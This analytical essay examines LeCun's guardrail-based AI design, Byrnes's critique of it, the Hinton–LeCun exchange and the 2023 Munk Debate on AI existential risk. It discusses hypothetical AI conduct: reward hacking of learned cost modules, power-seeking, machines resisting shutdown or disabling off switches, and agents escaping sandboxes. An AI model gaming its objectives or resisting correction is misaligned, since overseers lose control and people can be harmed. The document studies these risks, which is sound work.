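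In the lecture's design, the machine's task is separate from its guardrails. Nobody can alter the guardrails, and they apply to every state the machine predicts along the way as well as to the result. For long plans, the machine would work at several levels, with guardrails at each. To get from New York to Paris, for example, it would first plan to reach the airport, then plan how to find a taxi.

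LeCun put the idea most strongly in an interview in July 2025. The transcript, in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), has him saying that the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". Written as mathematics, that is a constrained minimisation:

Choose a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ to minimise C(s₀, …, sₙ)

subject to gᵢ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i* and every step *t*,

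where s₀ = Enc(x) and sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).

- x is what the sensors pick up, and Enc is the perception module that turns it into a description.
- sₜ is the machine's description of the world at step *t*, and aₜ is the action it would take then.
- Pred is the world model, and *n* is the number of steps the machine plans ahead.
- C is the cost of doing the task this way, for example the time it takes.
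- gᵢ measures how badly a state breaks guardrail *i*. It is zero or negative if the state keeps to the rule.

### A robot with a knife

One guardrail LeCun has suggested would stop a robot from swinging its arm near people, especially when it is holding a kitchen knife, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

Suppose a robot has to carry a knife across a kitchen and keep it at least 1 metre from people. If d(sₜ) is the distance in metres between the knife and the nearest person, the guardrail is g(sₜ) = 1 − d(sₜ). The shortest path takes 5 seconds but passes 0.2 metres from the cook, so g reaches 0.8 and the robot rejects it. Another path takes 9 seconds but stays at least 1.5 metres from everyone, so g never exceeds −0.5 and the robot takes it.

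The equations in the 2022 paper are less strict. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s), where each ICᵢ is a drive or rule and uᵢ is its weight. The machine adds this to the critic's prediction. A rule in the sum raises a bad plan's total cost without forbidding the plan, and the configurator can change the weights so that the machine focuses on different subgoals at different times.

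Suppose the robot minimises the time in seconds plus a penalty for each metre by which its closest approach falls short of the 1-metre distance. The fast path falls short by 0.8 metres.

| Version of the rule | Cost of the fast path | Cost of the safe path | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | Forbidden | 9 | Safe path |
| Penalty of 10 per metre | 13 | 9 | Safe path |
| Configurator lowers the penalty to 2 | 6.6 | 9 | Fast path |
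| Penalty of 10, but the safe path takes 20 seconds | 13 | 20 | Fast path |
| Strict limit, but the robot doesn't see the cook | 5 | 9 | Fast path |

A strict limit is clearly better than a penalty here, and LeCun's later descriptions imply one. But it can leave the robot with no permitted plan. If a child runs up and stops half a metre from the knife, the robot has already broken the rule, whatever it does next. The designer has to decide in advance whether the robot should freeze, back away or put the knife down, and any of these could hurt somebody.

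The last row shows a more serious problem. Suppose the cook is kneeling behind the counter to look in the oven, and the perception module reports an empty kitchen. The robot calculates that the fast path passes nobody and takes it, and the cook stands up as the knife goes by. The robot followed its rule at every step, because the rule applies to d(sₜ), the distance in its own description of the kitchen, but the cook's safety depends on the real distance. LeCun's lecture slides describe guardrails as making machines "safe by construction", but however the planner is built, its guarantees hold only if the perception module and the world model are accurate.

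LeCun acknowledges this problem in the slides, which list planning with inaccurate world models, and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain, among the problems still to solve. As a partial remedy, the slides suggest having the machine consider several possible futures and plan for either the average or the worst. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver who slows down at an intersection in case another car ignores its stop sign.

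If the robot estimates a 5% chance that someone is behind the counter, and the penalty is 10 per metre, the fast path has an average cost of 5.4 and the robot takes it. If it plans for the worst case, that cost rises to 13 and the robot takes the longer path. But someone might be behind any door, so a robot that prepared for everything imaginable would hardly move. Neither method helps with a possibility that the world model leaves out.

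The robot also looks again after every action or every few actions, so it may notice the cook in time. But small error rates still add up, much as LeCun says they do for language models. If the robot misses a person and fails to correct the mistake on one trip in 10,000, and makes 100 trips a day, it has a 63% chance of at least one such failure within 100 days.

Another difficulty is that the machine wouldn't always plan. It has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. In the 2022 paper's design, it can therefore turn a practised plan into a habit. A separate network learns to copy the planner's choices and then picks actions directly from what the machine perceives, without using the world model or the costs. A robot that had learned the 9-second path as a habit might follow it even when somebody was standing there. Engineers could keep a guardrail check running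 during habits, but the machine would lose some of the speed and spare capacity that habits are meant to provide.

### Byrnes's critique

Better sensors would make accidents such as missing a cook behind a counter rarer. But Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, thinks LeCun's machine would also tend to seek out the errors in its own safeguards. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (May 2023), he accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind machines, since human brains sometimes produce kind people. But he argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module to get that result.

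Byrnes first objects to some of the drives the paper suggests building in, including equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity. A robot that is "hungry" when its battery is low, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to sweet-talk them or to find a socket it can use without permission. Pain and curiosity cause similar problems. Byrnes argues that removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because a goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives a machine reasons to seek power, and the machine may need curiosity to learn at all.

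The point about hunger and pain is weaker against LeCun's later version, in which he gives the machine a task and guardrails and says little about bodily drives. But the 2024 slides still list objectives for curiosity among the things researchers need to work out. In LeCun and Manyika's 2026 interview, *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun said a machine should be able to tell when its prediction is unreliable. It should then take the action, see what happens and correct its model, much as babies in highchairs throw toys on the floor to learn about gravity. A machine that learns this way seeks out situations that its world model predicts badly, where its guardrails are also least reliable. It would need a rule about where to experiment, and that rule would depend on the same perception as its other rules.

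Byrnes's second objection is to the drives that are supposed to make the machine kind. The paper mentions taking pleasure in people's joy, company and praise, and finding their pain unpleasant, but it doesn't say how to turn these drives into code. Byrnes guesses that people would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame for things like whether nearby people are happy, whether anybody is praising the robot and whether anybody is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and engineers would then freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

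A machine with this network could get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them so much heroin that they kept thanking it. Byrnes doesn't say it would do exactly that, but he argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect it not to do something similar. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any in its training, and the critic has to predict those scores in equally unfamiliar situations. Bengio had already warned LeCun in 2019 about errors in a learned critic. Byrnes's version of the problem has two learned components, either of which can be wrong, and a planner that searches for whatever they rate highly.

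He gives the example of a machine that seeks out films of happy people because the films happen to trigger a high score from the frozen network. It starts making its own films and finds that certain odd textures score far higher than any real person's happiness would. The machine then has a reason to stop people from turning the film off.

The kitchen robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose steam hides people from its cameras, and taking the lid off a boiling pot adds 1 second to the fast path, for a total of 6. A world model that has learned how steam affects the camera image may predict a state with no person in it. The dangerous plan would then pass the guardrail, and the robot would choose it over the 9-second path because it is faster, without any aim of hurting the cook. LeCun's design includes a short-term memory, so a well-built robot should keep track of the cook through the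 steam. But that fix handles only the case its designers anticipated, and a planner that considers more plans is more likely to find another dangerous one that passes the guardrail.

Some readers of the critique replied that the cost module would receive the machine's own processed description of the world rather than raw video, and that steam or odd textures might matter less in that description. Byrnes agreed that this could help with the frozen network's errors, though not with the critic's. But the description is made of numbers whose meaning shifts as the machine learns, while the cost module is supposed to stay the same forever. If a certain number means "person nearby" when engineers install the module and something else a year later, the module will still respond as if it meant "person nearby".

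One commenter proposed letting the world model change only slowly, perhaps only a little every five years, so that people and safeguards could keep up. This might work, but the machine would lose much of the ability to learn that LeCun wants the architecture for. Byrnes also considered penalising plans that look unfamiliar. He saw some promise in this, but thought the obvious methods would severely limit the machine's ability to learn and invent.

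Byrnes's critique also bears on whether safety work can wait. LeCun's architecture exists mostly on paper, but it was specific enough for Byrnes to find problems and for others to suggest repairs. Byrnes thinks researchers already know enough to make progress on the cost module, and he urged LeCun to join in. He warns that if they leave it until last, they may learn how to build a capable and callous machine, and perhaps publish the method, before anyone knows how to build a kind one.

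### Are guardrails like laws?

In the Harvard slides, LeCun's general answer to the alignment problem is trial and error, with tests in closed environments called sandboxes. As in 2019, he compares designing objectives to legislation: "It's called law making."

One advantage of LeCun's guardrails over laws is that they don't rely on punishment, which might not deter a powerful machine. The planner discards every plan above the limit, so it cannot choose to exceed it.

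But laws can be vague, because a judge works out afterwards what they mean in a particular case. A guardrail has to be correct in advance for every state the planner evaluates. Suppose the rule covers any knife in the robot's hand. The robot could put the knife on a trolley and push it quickly past the cook. The rule would permit this 5-second path, although a judge would see at once that it defeats the rule's purpose.

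Some of LeCun's suggested guardrails are also much harder to write than others. A sensor can measure distance from a knife, but subservience to humans and empathy, which he put on the same list in 2025, require the machine to judge what people want and how they feel. A superhuman machine would depend most on these two guardrails, since it could do many things that nobody had thought to write a rule about. Even a machine that always did as its owner asked might learn to persuade the owner to ask for something easier.

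In the July 2025 interview, LeCun admitted that designing or training the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thought it feasible. He put the chance of an AI system doing something dangerous at about the same as that of your next jetliner blowing up. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, pointed out that governments regulate aircraft far more heavily than AI. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also has to pass tests and get official approval, and that chatbots don't need this because the risk of major harm is small. His reply is fair for existing products, but we know the risk of flying is low from millions of flights, and there is no such record for a machine that nobody has built.

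Testing also depends on good sandboxes. LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that other companies' agents had escaped from sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He was criticizing those companies, but a leaky sandbox would be at least as dangerous for someone who plans to get guardrails right by trial and error.

People could also remove the guardrails. LeCun wants the main AI systems to be open source, with shared guardrails and different groups adapting the rest. Fixing the guardrails in place stops the machine from altering them, but a person who has downloaded the code can still delete them. In his slides, LeCun responds that the "Good Guys' AI police" will deal with bad people's AI. Safety would then depend on other AI systems rather than on the design of the dangerous machine.

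### Mothers and servants

Hinton thinks forced obedience will fail. The organisers of the July 2025 interview had planned a debate between him and LeCun, but it did not take place, and the two appeared on successive days. They had a brief exchange the following month.

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August, Hinton argued that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with "maternal instincts"*). He said the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so researchers should try to make AI care about people as a mother cares about her child. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. On CNN he added that without these maternal instincts in AI "we're going to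 be history", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*.

LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", by which he meant objective-driven AI. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails, alongside many simple ones like the rule about the knife. All of these guardrails would be the machine's equivalent of instincts. LeCun noted that evolution had given parents drives to protect their offspring and sometimes to defer to them. As a side effect, humans and many other animals also look after helpless creatures of other species.

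Both men want to give machines the right motives from the start, and neither expects people to keep control of smarter machines by force. But a mother responds to her baby without obeying it. She gets out of bed when it cries, and she also takes scissors away from it even if it protests.

Suppose a drunk man tells his household robot to hand over the car keys. If submission and empathy are both strict limits, the robot has no permitted plan, because refusing would violate submission and obeying would violate empathy. The designer therefore has to decide which limit takes priority.

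A designer who uses penalties makes the same decision less openly. Suppose the penalty is 3 for disobeying and 20 for a crash. If the robot puts the chance of a crash at 10%, the expected penalty for obeying is 2, which is less than 3, so the robot obeys. At 20%, the expected penalty is 4, so it keeps the keys. Whether the man is in charge depends on the robot's estimate of the danger.

With car keys, most people would probably side with the caring robot. That is harder if the machine runs a country's hospitals and the government orders it to shut down. If the machine cares about the patients and believes they will die without it, it has a reason to resist even if it has no ambition. It may also be mistaken. The off-switch game solves only part of this problem. Its robot defers to people while it doubts its own judgement, but a caring machine may be as sure it is right as a mother keeping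 scissors from her child.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Want to Ensure AI Never Threatens Humanity?* distinguishes an AI that wants to stay under human control from one that is simply good for us, and calls the second an easier goal. This seems doubtful, because people can tell a submissive machine to stop when it is wrong about what is good for them, whereas a caring machine with the same wrong idea may not listen. The advantage of a caring machine is that it might refuse a cruel master, which matters because somebody has to give a submissive machine its orders. TechCentral.ie objects that a small, privileged group at a few companies builds AI, and that the systems will reflect the outlook of that group and of the people who pay it.

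Hinton and LeCun also differ on how to keep a machine's motives from changing. LeCun would make the cost module impossible for the machine to alter. Hinton expects machines to protect their maternal instinct themselves, since a mother who doesn't want her child to die won't want to stop caring about it. Instrumental convergence, usually seen as a danger, would then help keep machines safe. Hinton's approach may also work better if machines build other machines. A planner with an unalterable module could still write a program without one, unless a guardrail forbids it, but a machine that cared about people would have its own reason not to create a successor that didn't.

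However, Hinton said only that "most of them" would want to keep the maternal instinct. Perrigo's reply to LeCun applies to the rest, because the machines without the instinct would be the most likely to seize power. In the press reports of his talk, Hinton also did not explain how to give a machine maternal instincts.

The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that anybody can give a machine maternal instincts, as Hinton proposes. According to TechCentral.ie's summary, he objects that these instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms in humans. Computers don't have hormones or bodies, so on this view a "maternal" AI is only a metaphor. In response to Thagard, Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees that Hinton's proposal won't work but argues that biochemistry isn't the only reason, because a machine's simulation of emotion is also "strategic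 and unreasonable".

Thagard may well be right that no machine will feel what a mother feels. But people's safety depends on what the machine does, and a planner can avoid hurting somebody because its objective penalizes the plan, without feeling anything. So Thagard's objection damages Hinton's metaphor more than LeCun's design. The point about strategy threatens both proposals, since a machine that is kind because kindness serves its goals may stop when something else serves them better. Byrnes makes a similar point about sociopaths, who can act kindly to win trust but don't become kind when others treat them well.

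### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun can now try out his design at AMI Labs. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that the company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

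AMI Labs doesn't seem to have published a test of the guardrails it promises. LeCun's recent statements also describe intentions. He told Manyika that even if AI systems become better researchers than people, "we will still be their boss". He compared them to doctoral students working for a supervisor, except that students are supposed to become independent eventually.

Randall Balestriero, who has written papers with LeCun, published results in October 2026 that give some idea of how well this kind of planner performs. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a system that samples possible actions, predicts their results and picks the best. It uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), LeCun's preferred type of world model, which predicts an abstract description of what will happen and ignores details such as the exact pattern of a carpet. The system succeeded at 89.7% of tasks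 that involve a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and at 46.2% of long tasks, up from 10.9%. It also planned 32.3 times faster.

This is rapid progress on the part of the design that makes a machine capable. The abstract reports nothing about guardrails, and a robot can fail at a task without hurting anyone. But guardrails rely on the same predictions as the task, so if a robot's plans for long tasks fail more than half the time, guardrails don't yet offer much protection over the same period. The system can also act without planning, and in that mode LeCun's design wouldn't check the guardrails.

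AMI Labs could test Byrnes's argument without waiting for human-level AI. It could put a robot with a blunt knife in a kitchen with dummies, some of them partly hidden, and count how often the knife came within a metre of a dummy. It could then repeat the test with more time for the planner to search. If LeCun is right, the count should stay the same or fall as the planner gets better, but if Byrnes is right, it should eventually rise, even though the robot's own records show that it never broke the rule.

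## What happened at the Munk Debate, and did debating change any minds?

LeCun presented his plan for obedient machines to a general audience on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Toronto series on public issues. He and Mitchell argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and Bengio and Tegmark argued for it. The debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023).

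Mitchell had opposed almost the same motion in February 2021, when she debated Russell on the series' podcast. He argued that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). ChatGPT came out between the two debates, but Mitchell still did not share Russell's view.

### The opening speeches

Tegmark spoke first, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. He argued that technology grows exponentially more powerful and that the damage it can do has grown too, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons. LeCun had told him on Twitter that gradual refinement would make AI safe. Tegmark replied that this may work for weaker technologies, but not for machines that outdo people at persuasion, business and science.

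He then described three routes to disaster. A machine might pursue a goal that doesn't match ours and wipe us out as a by-product, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient machine to do it. Or machines might outcompete people. In an interview before the debate, published by The Hub (2023), Tegmark called this the most obvious route, though people rarely discuss it. Companies with AI chief executives would beat those without, as would armies and governments run by AI, until people were neither in control nor needed.

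LeCun accepted that current systems may be uncontrollable and proposed objective-driven AI as the remedy. He expected the work to be long and hard, as it had been with turbojets. He also argued for open-source AI, which millions of people could contribute to and check, as they do with Wikipedia.

In an interview with The Hub, LeCun had gone further and called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe". He said that if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. He didn't expect that to happen, and bet that such models would disappear within five years, by mid-2028. His opposition to the motion therefore depended partly on his forecast that other designs would replace language models. By his account, anyone who expects language models to reach human level has a reason to worry.

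Bengio argued that the brain is a machine, so there is no scientific reason why people can't build one as clever. He said this might take a few years or a few decades. Once the method was available, he warned, somebody could use it to break through computer security or manipulate people online, and the machines might also acquire a goal of preserving themselves. He stressed that people losing control of their future would be an existential catastrophe even if it didn't kill everybody. He said nobody had yet given him a convincing reason not to worry, but he was open to one.

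Mitchell spoke last and denied that AI was an existential threat in the near future. She thought it was a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but lacks the common sense to know that "fix climate change" doesn't mean "get rid of the humans". She said terrorists might use AI, but they can already find out how to make weapons online, and an attack would still have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. She compared unfounded fears about AI to unfounded fears about vaccines, which can deprive people of real benefits.

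### Where the arguments met

Bengio used LeCun's plan against him, arguing that proposing solutions to the safety problem means "there is a problem that needs to be fixed", as quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, a forum post of October 2025. LeCun could accept this without giving up his position. He expected engineers to start with systems about as smart as a mouse and make sure each stage behaved well before building the next, and he thought the remaining risk was negligible.

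Tegmark asked how LeCun would stop somebody from telling a submissive machine to take over the world. LeCun answered that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, so they will have the more powerful AI. He pointed to social networks, which use AI to take down a growing share of hate speech and propaganda. But nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread, the way a network can delete a post an hour late and still limit the harm. LeCun's side granted that attackers sometimes have the advantage but saw no reason to think they always would with AI. That is a fair point, but defenders would have to stop every attack that threatened everyone.

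His answer also assumes that the good people know how to make a powerful machine obey. If nobody knows how, there are no powerful good machines to use against the bad ones. Byrnes, who had criticised LeCun's architecture the month before, raised this objection after watching the debate.

A commenter on Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (2023) thought Mitchell's opponents had missed the obvious answer to her point about common sense, which is that a machine may understand what people want and not care. Byrnes divides common sense into knowledge of facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and a sense of right and wrong. A sociopath can have the first and know about the second without being moved by it.

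Mitchell's argument works against stories in which a machine misunderstands its instructions, but not against Russell's coffee robot, which could know that people want a working off switch and disable it anyway. The speakers for the motion came close to making this point later, when the discussion turned to whether intelligence is good in itself. They replied that a cleverer Hitler would have been worse, and that it was naive to expect a machine to care about people just because it was smart.

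Mitchell also recalled that people had predicted superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s, and had been wrong. Tegmark, on the other side, pointed to the opposite mistake, telling The Hub that only three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought mastering language was decades away. These examples suggest that researchers' predictions can be too early or too late, which is as much a problem for a confident forecast of "not in the foreseeable future" as for one of "within five years".

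The argument about competition held up best. Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, asked whether people might hand over their decisions one by one because machines made better ones. Opponents of the motion answered that writing and calculators hadn't taken away anyone's abilities, and that companies using AI wouldn't necessarily do better. Supporters replied that people could still earn a living with their brains after machines became stronger than them, but superhuman AI would take away that option too.

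LeCun's promise of docile machines doesn't answer Tegmark's argument, because every machine in Tegmark's story already obeys its owner. The owner gives it more authority because a rival has done the same. Mitchell's answer is more relevant, since she thinks AI won't be capable enough to replace people in everything they do. But she was speaking of the near future, so the problem could still arise later.

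None of the four changed their position much in their closing speeches. Mitchell repeated that talk of extinction draws attention away from real harms, such as bias and disinformation. Bengio said that society has to prepare before the dangerous systems exist. LeCun expected people to find countermeasures to AI's side effects, as they had with the internet. Tegmark asked for humility and pointed out that nobody needed to be certain of disaster to vote for the motion.

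Before the debate, The Hub asked each debater which opposing argument deserved the most credence. Mitchell named the misuse of AI by bad actors, which she called the only plausible scenario. LeCun named the question of how to design AI for safety, but said he had a solution and wasn't worried. Tegmark and Bengio talked about their hopes for regulation and research, and neither offered a reason to think the danger might be small.

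### How the opponents won with about a third of the vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. When Griffiths asked whether they might change their minds during the evening, 92% said yes. The side that increases its share of the vote wins a Munk Debate, even if it remains in the minority. To win, Bengio and Tegmark had to finish above 67%, and LeCun and Mitchell above 33%.

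The voting system then broke down. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, declared a provisional draw and promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a final swing of 3 points against the motion and lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners, though roughly 64% of voters still supported the motion. Other accounts, including Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, put the swing at 4 points. The difference may come from rounding.

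Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinion, but that figure is the net swing in the vote. The swing would also have been 3 points if 13% of the audience had moved against the motion and 10% towards it, and almost a quarter would then have changed sides.

It's also possible that nobody changed sides. Suppose 1,000 people came, 670 for the motion and 330 against. If 60% of the supporters and 68% of the opponents returned the emailed ballot, the count would be 402 to 224, or 64% to 36%. The whole swing would then come from opponents being slightly more likely to vote. Even a random sample of 500 ballots would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

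The audience was not a representative sample of the public either, since people had paid to attend a debate on the subject. Other events on AI risk attract equally unusual crowds. In March 2026, Harvard hosted a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 attendees completed surveys both before and after the talk, and that their median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%. Each person's two answers could be compared, which wasn't possible with the Munk vote. But both results measure what some interested people thought after hearing skilled speakers, which is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

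Von Wendt nevertheless tried to explain why his side had lost. He describes himself as heavily biased and had expected an easy win for Bengio and Tegmark. He suggests that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look like the moderate on stage, while Bengio and Tegmark said nearly the same thing as each other. He also thinks audiences already know the idea that people have always been afraid of new technology, but find an argument about a machine's intermediate goals new and harder to follow. Next time, he recommends pairing somebody like Bengio with somebody more extreme, such as Yudkowsky.

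This is plausible advice for debaters, but von Wendt wrote it when the reported result was 61% to 39%. The swing he was trying to explain was half as large by the organiser's later figure. Another reader of his post had the opposite impression, thinking that LeCun and Mitchell had the best arguments and that Tegmark relied on straw men. That reader still came away closer to Bengio's view, because Bengio was the only speaker who had told them anything new.

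Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who discussed the debate on the podcast MLST, found the arguments largely speculative. They complained that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism by which AI would lead to extinction. Tegmark named three routes but didn't explain any of them step by step. A speaker who does explain each step faces another difficulty, because a critic can truthfully call the resulting scenario improbable. If it has five steps and each is 70% likely, the whole scenario is only 17% likely. The motion, however, was about the total risk from all such scenarios, including those nobody on stage had thought of.

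### A threat, or the size of a threat?

Von Wendt made a table of what he understood each speaker to believe, and Bengio corrected one entry in the comments. Bengio had mentioned a 10% to 50% chance of superhuman AI, and von Wendt had mistaken this for the risk of catastrophe. Bengio got the figure from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

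| Speaker | Superhuman AI in the foreseeable future? | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | More than 10% |
| Bengio | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | No figure |
| LeCun | Yes, though important parts are missing | About the same as from an asteroid |
| Mitchell | No | Negligible |

Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million, according to von Wendt. If LeCun accepted that figure, his and Tegmark's estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of at least 10 million. Agreeing on a definition of "threat" would not remove that disagreement about probability.

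The wording of the motion still confused the debate. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." His opponents also conceded that the risk wasn't zero, so on that reading all four speakers agreed with the motion. The post suggests it would have been better to debate whether to slow down AI research, or whether to release the most advanced models as open source. Either question would have forced the speakers to say how much risk was too much.

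The debaters also used different meanings of "existential". Griffiths read out Bostrom's definition, which covers both human extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Bengio used the second part when he talked about losing control. In her interview with The Hub, Mitchell described an existential risk as something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity". The broader definition makes the motion easier to defend, but it probably wouldn't have changed Mitchell's vote, because she told Griffiths that she didn't believe in a post-human world.

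Byrnes found a subtler confusion in the exchange between LeCun and Bengio. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. In Byrnes's analogy, an outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through modern cities, but if a fire chief thought that way, fire would soon spread through the city.

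Bengio and LeCun disagreed about whether safety work would succeed. LeCun expected it to, because he believed that he had a design and that nobody would want a dangerous machine. Bengio doubted that people would manage it in time without government action. Even without this factual disagreement, they could have described the risk differently. If both had believed the risk was 20% with nobody working on safety and 0.1% with enough people working on it, Bengio could still have called AI an existential threat and LeCun could still have called the risk very small.

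Byrnes thought all four speakers kept changing the subject to dates and language models, although the motion mentioned neither. He points out that if astronomers saw a giant meteor that was going to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an "existential threat". He was particularly annoyed with Bengio for nearly conceding that people need to worry only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. That doesn't seem to have been Bengio's view. He told The Hub that he would be worried even if superhuman AI was 20 years away, and that work should start whether the wait was three years or 30.

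The speakers also shifted from discussing the size of the risk to what governments should do about it. These are separate questions. Byrnes, for example, thinks the risk is very large but was weakly against the ban on large training runs that people were then proposing. He had a similar complaint about Mitchell's claim that extinction talk is a distraction. Whether it distracts people from more important things depends on how likely extinction is, which was the question under debate. If the chance is above 10% in the next 50 years, as Byrnes believes, it deserves attention even if other problems then get less. His last complaint was that both sides chose arguments partly for the mood they conveyed.

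LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, disagreed with each other almost as much as with Bengio. One speaker imagined everyone on a boat, with Bengio warning of a waterfall ahead, Mitchell asking whether there is one, and others confident that they will find a solution when they get closer. LeCun held that last view, which is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's. She was calm mainly because she thought superhuman AI was out of sight. That would make LeCun's design unnecessary, but he thought such AI might be a few decades away, which would undermine her reason for calm.

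### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

The best-known changes of mind came before the debate and did not result from debating. In May 2023, soon after leaving Google, Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). He had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan.

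Part of his reason was that when one copy of a digital model learns something, all the other copies can have it at once. He compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them finds out (Fortune (2023)). If 10,000 copies each studied something different for an hour and then pooled the results, every copy would have 10,000 hours of learning, which would take a person more than a year without sleep.

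Hinton relied on history to explain why he expects machines that overtake people to be dangerous. He told an interviewer that he didn't know "any examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things", The Decoder (2023) reported. Two years later he cited one, the baby who controls its mother, and based his proposal for maternal instincts on it. He said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that "nobody really knows" what will happen.

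LeCun told The Hub that Hinton, his old friend, had had "some sort of epiphany" a few months earlier. In LeCun's account, Hinton used to think human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away and now thought it might be 20, so he had begun to consider consequences that hadn't worried him before. LeCun said others had thought about these consequences for a long time and reached a different conclusion about whether intelligent systems would want to dominate.

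LeCun had a point, since the discovery that upset Hinton gave LeCun little reason to change his mind. It had mainly changed Hinton's forecast of how soon machines would surpass people, and LeCun already agreed that they would, possibly within decades. But LeCun's reply deals only with the desire to dominate. Hinton's worry about control would remain even if machines had no such desire, because an agent can resist control just to finish its task.

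Bengio has explained his change of mind several times, with a different emphasis each time. In June 2023 he told The Hub that recent advances had convinced him, though they came from more computing power and data rather than new science. He also knew that many researchers were working on the ability to reason, which the systems still lacked. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him, only in the previous few months, to think through the connection between intelligence and power. He said people had always built tools to gain power, but these tools might end up with more power than their makers.

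In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) says that he already knew some of the arguments from books and conversations but didn't take them seriously. Then he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He says that love, not fear, made him change course, which was hard because he had been a great believer in the benefits of AI. By October 2026 he was blaming his earlier calm on motivated reasoning. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to those who warned them much earlier.

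These accounts are compatible. ChatGPT made the danger seem near, and thinking of his grandchild made him weigh arguments he had known about for years. He had already said in the 2019 thread that it wasn't too early to study misalignment.

Worry about a grandchild is as likely to distort someone's judgment as love of his work, so Bengio's feelings explain why he looked at the arguments again but can't show that they are right. That he and Hinton both changed their minds still carries some weight, because doing so went against their own interests. Each had to accept that his life's work might do great harm.

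### Hinton and Ng look for a consensus

In late May 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced. Ng respected both men, but he wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), a letter to his readers, that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He worried more about bias, lost jobs and the concentration of power. He also noted that people had once blamed elevators for brain fever and called the car "the devil wagon".

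But Ng felt an ethical duty to make sure he understood the risk, so he promised to talk to people who believed in it and report back. One of them was Hinton. AIM's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* describes their conversation that June. They agreed that AI researchers needed something like the consensus among climate scientists. Hinton said that as long as researchers disagree, other people can pick whichever opinion suits their agenda.

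They thought researchers should start by asking whether chatbots understand what they write. If a model only counts which words often occur together, it is easier to dismiss as a threat. Both leaned towards thinking that models do understand. To predict the next word, a model turns words into features and computes how those features interact, which they saw as more than statistics.

The conversation was friendlier than the debate and seems to have been more productive, because the two men found a narrower question that evidence might settle. But it didn't change Ng's mind. He continued to oppose a pause, and by October he and Hinton were arguing on X over whether talk of extinction served large companies.

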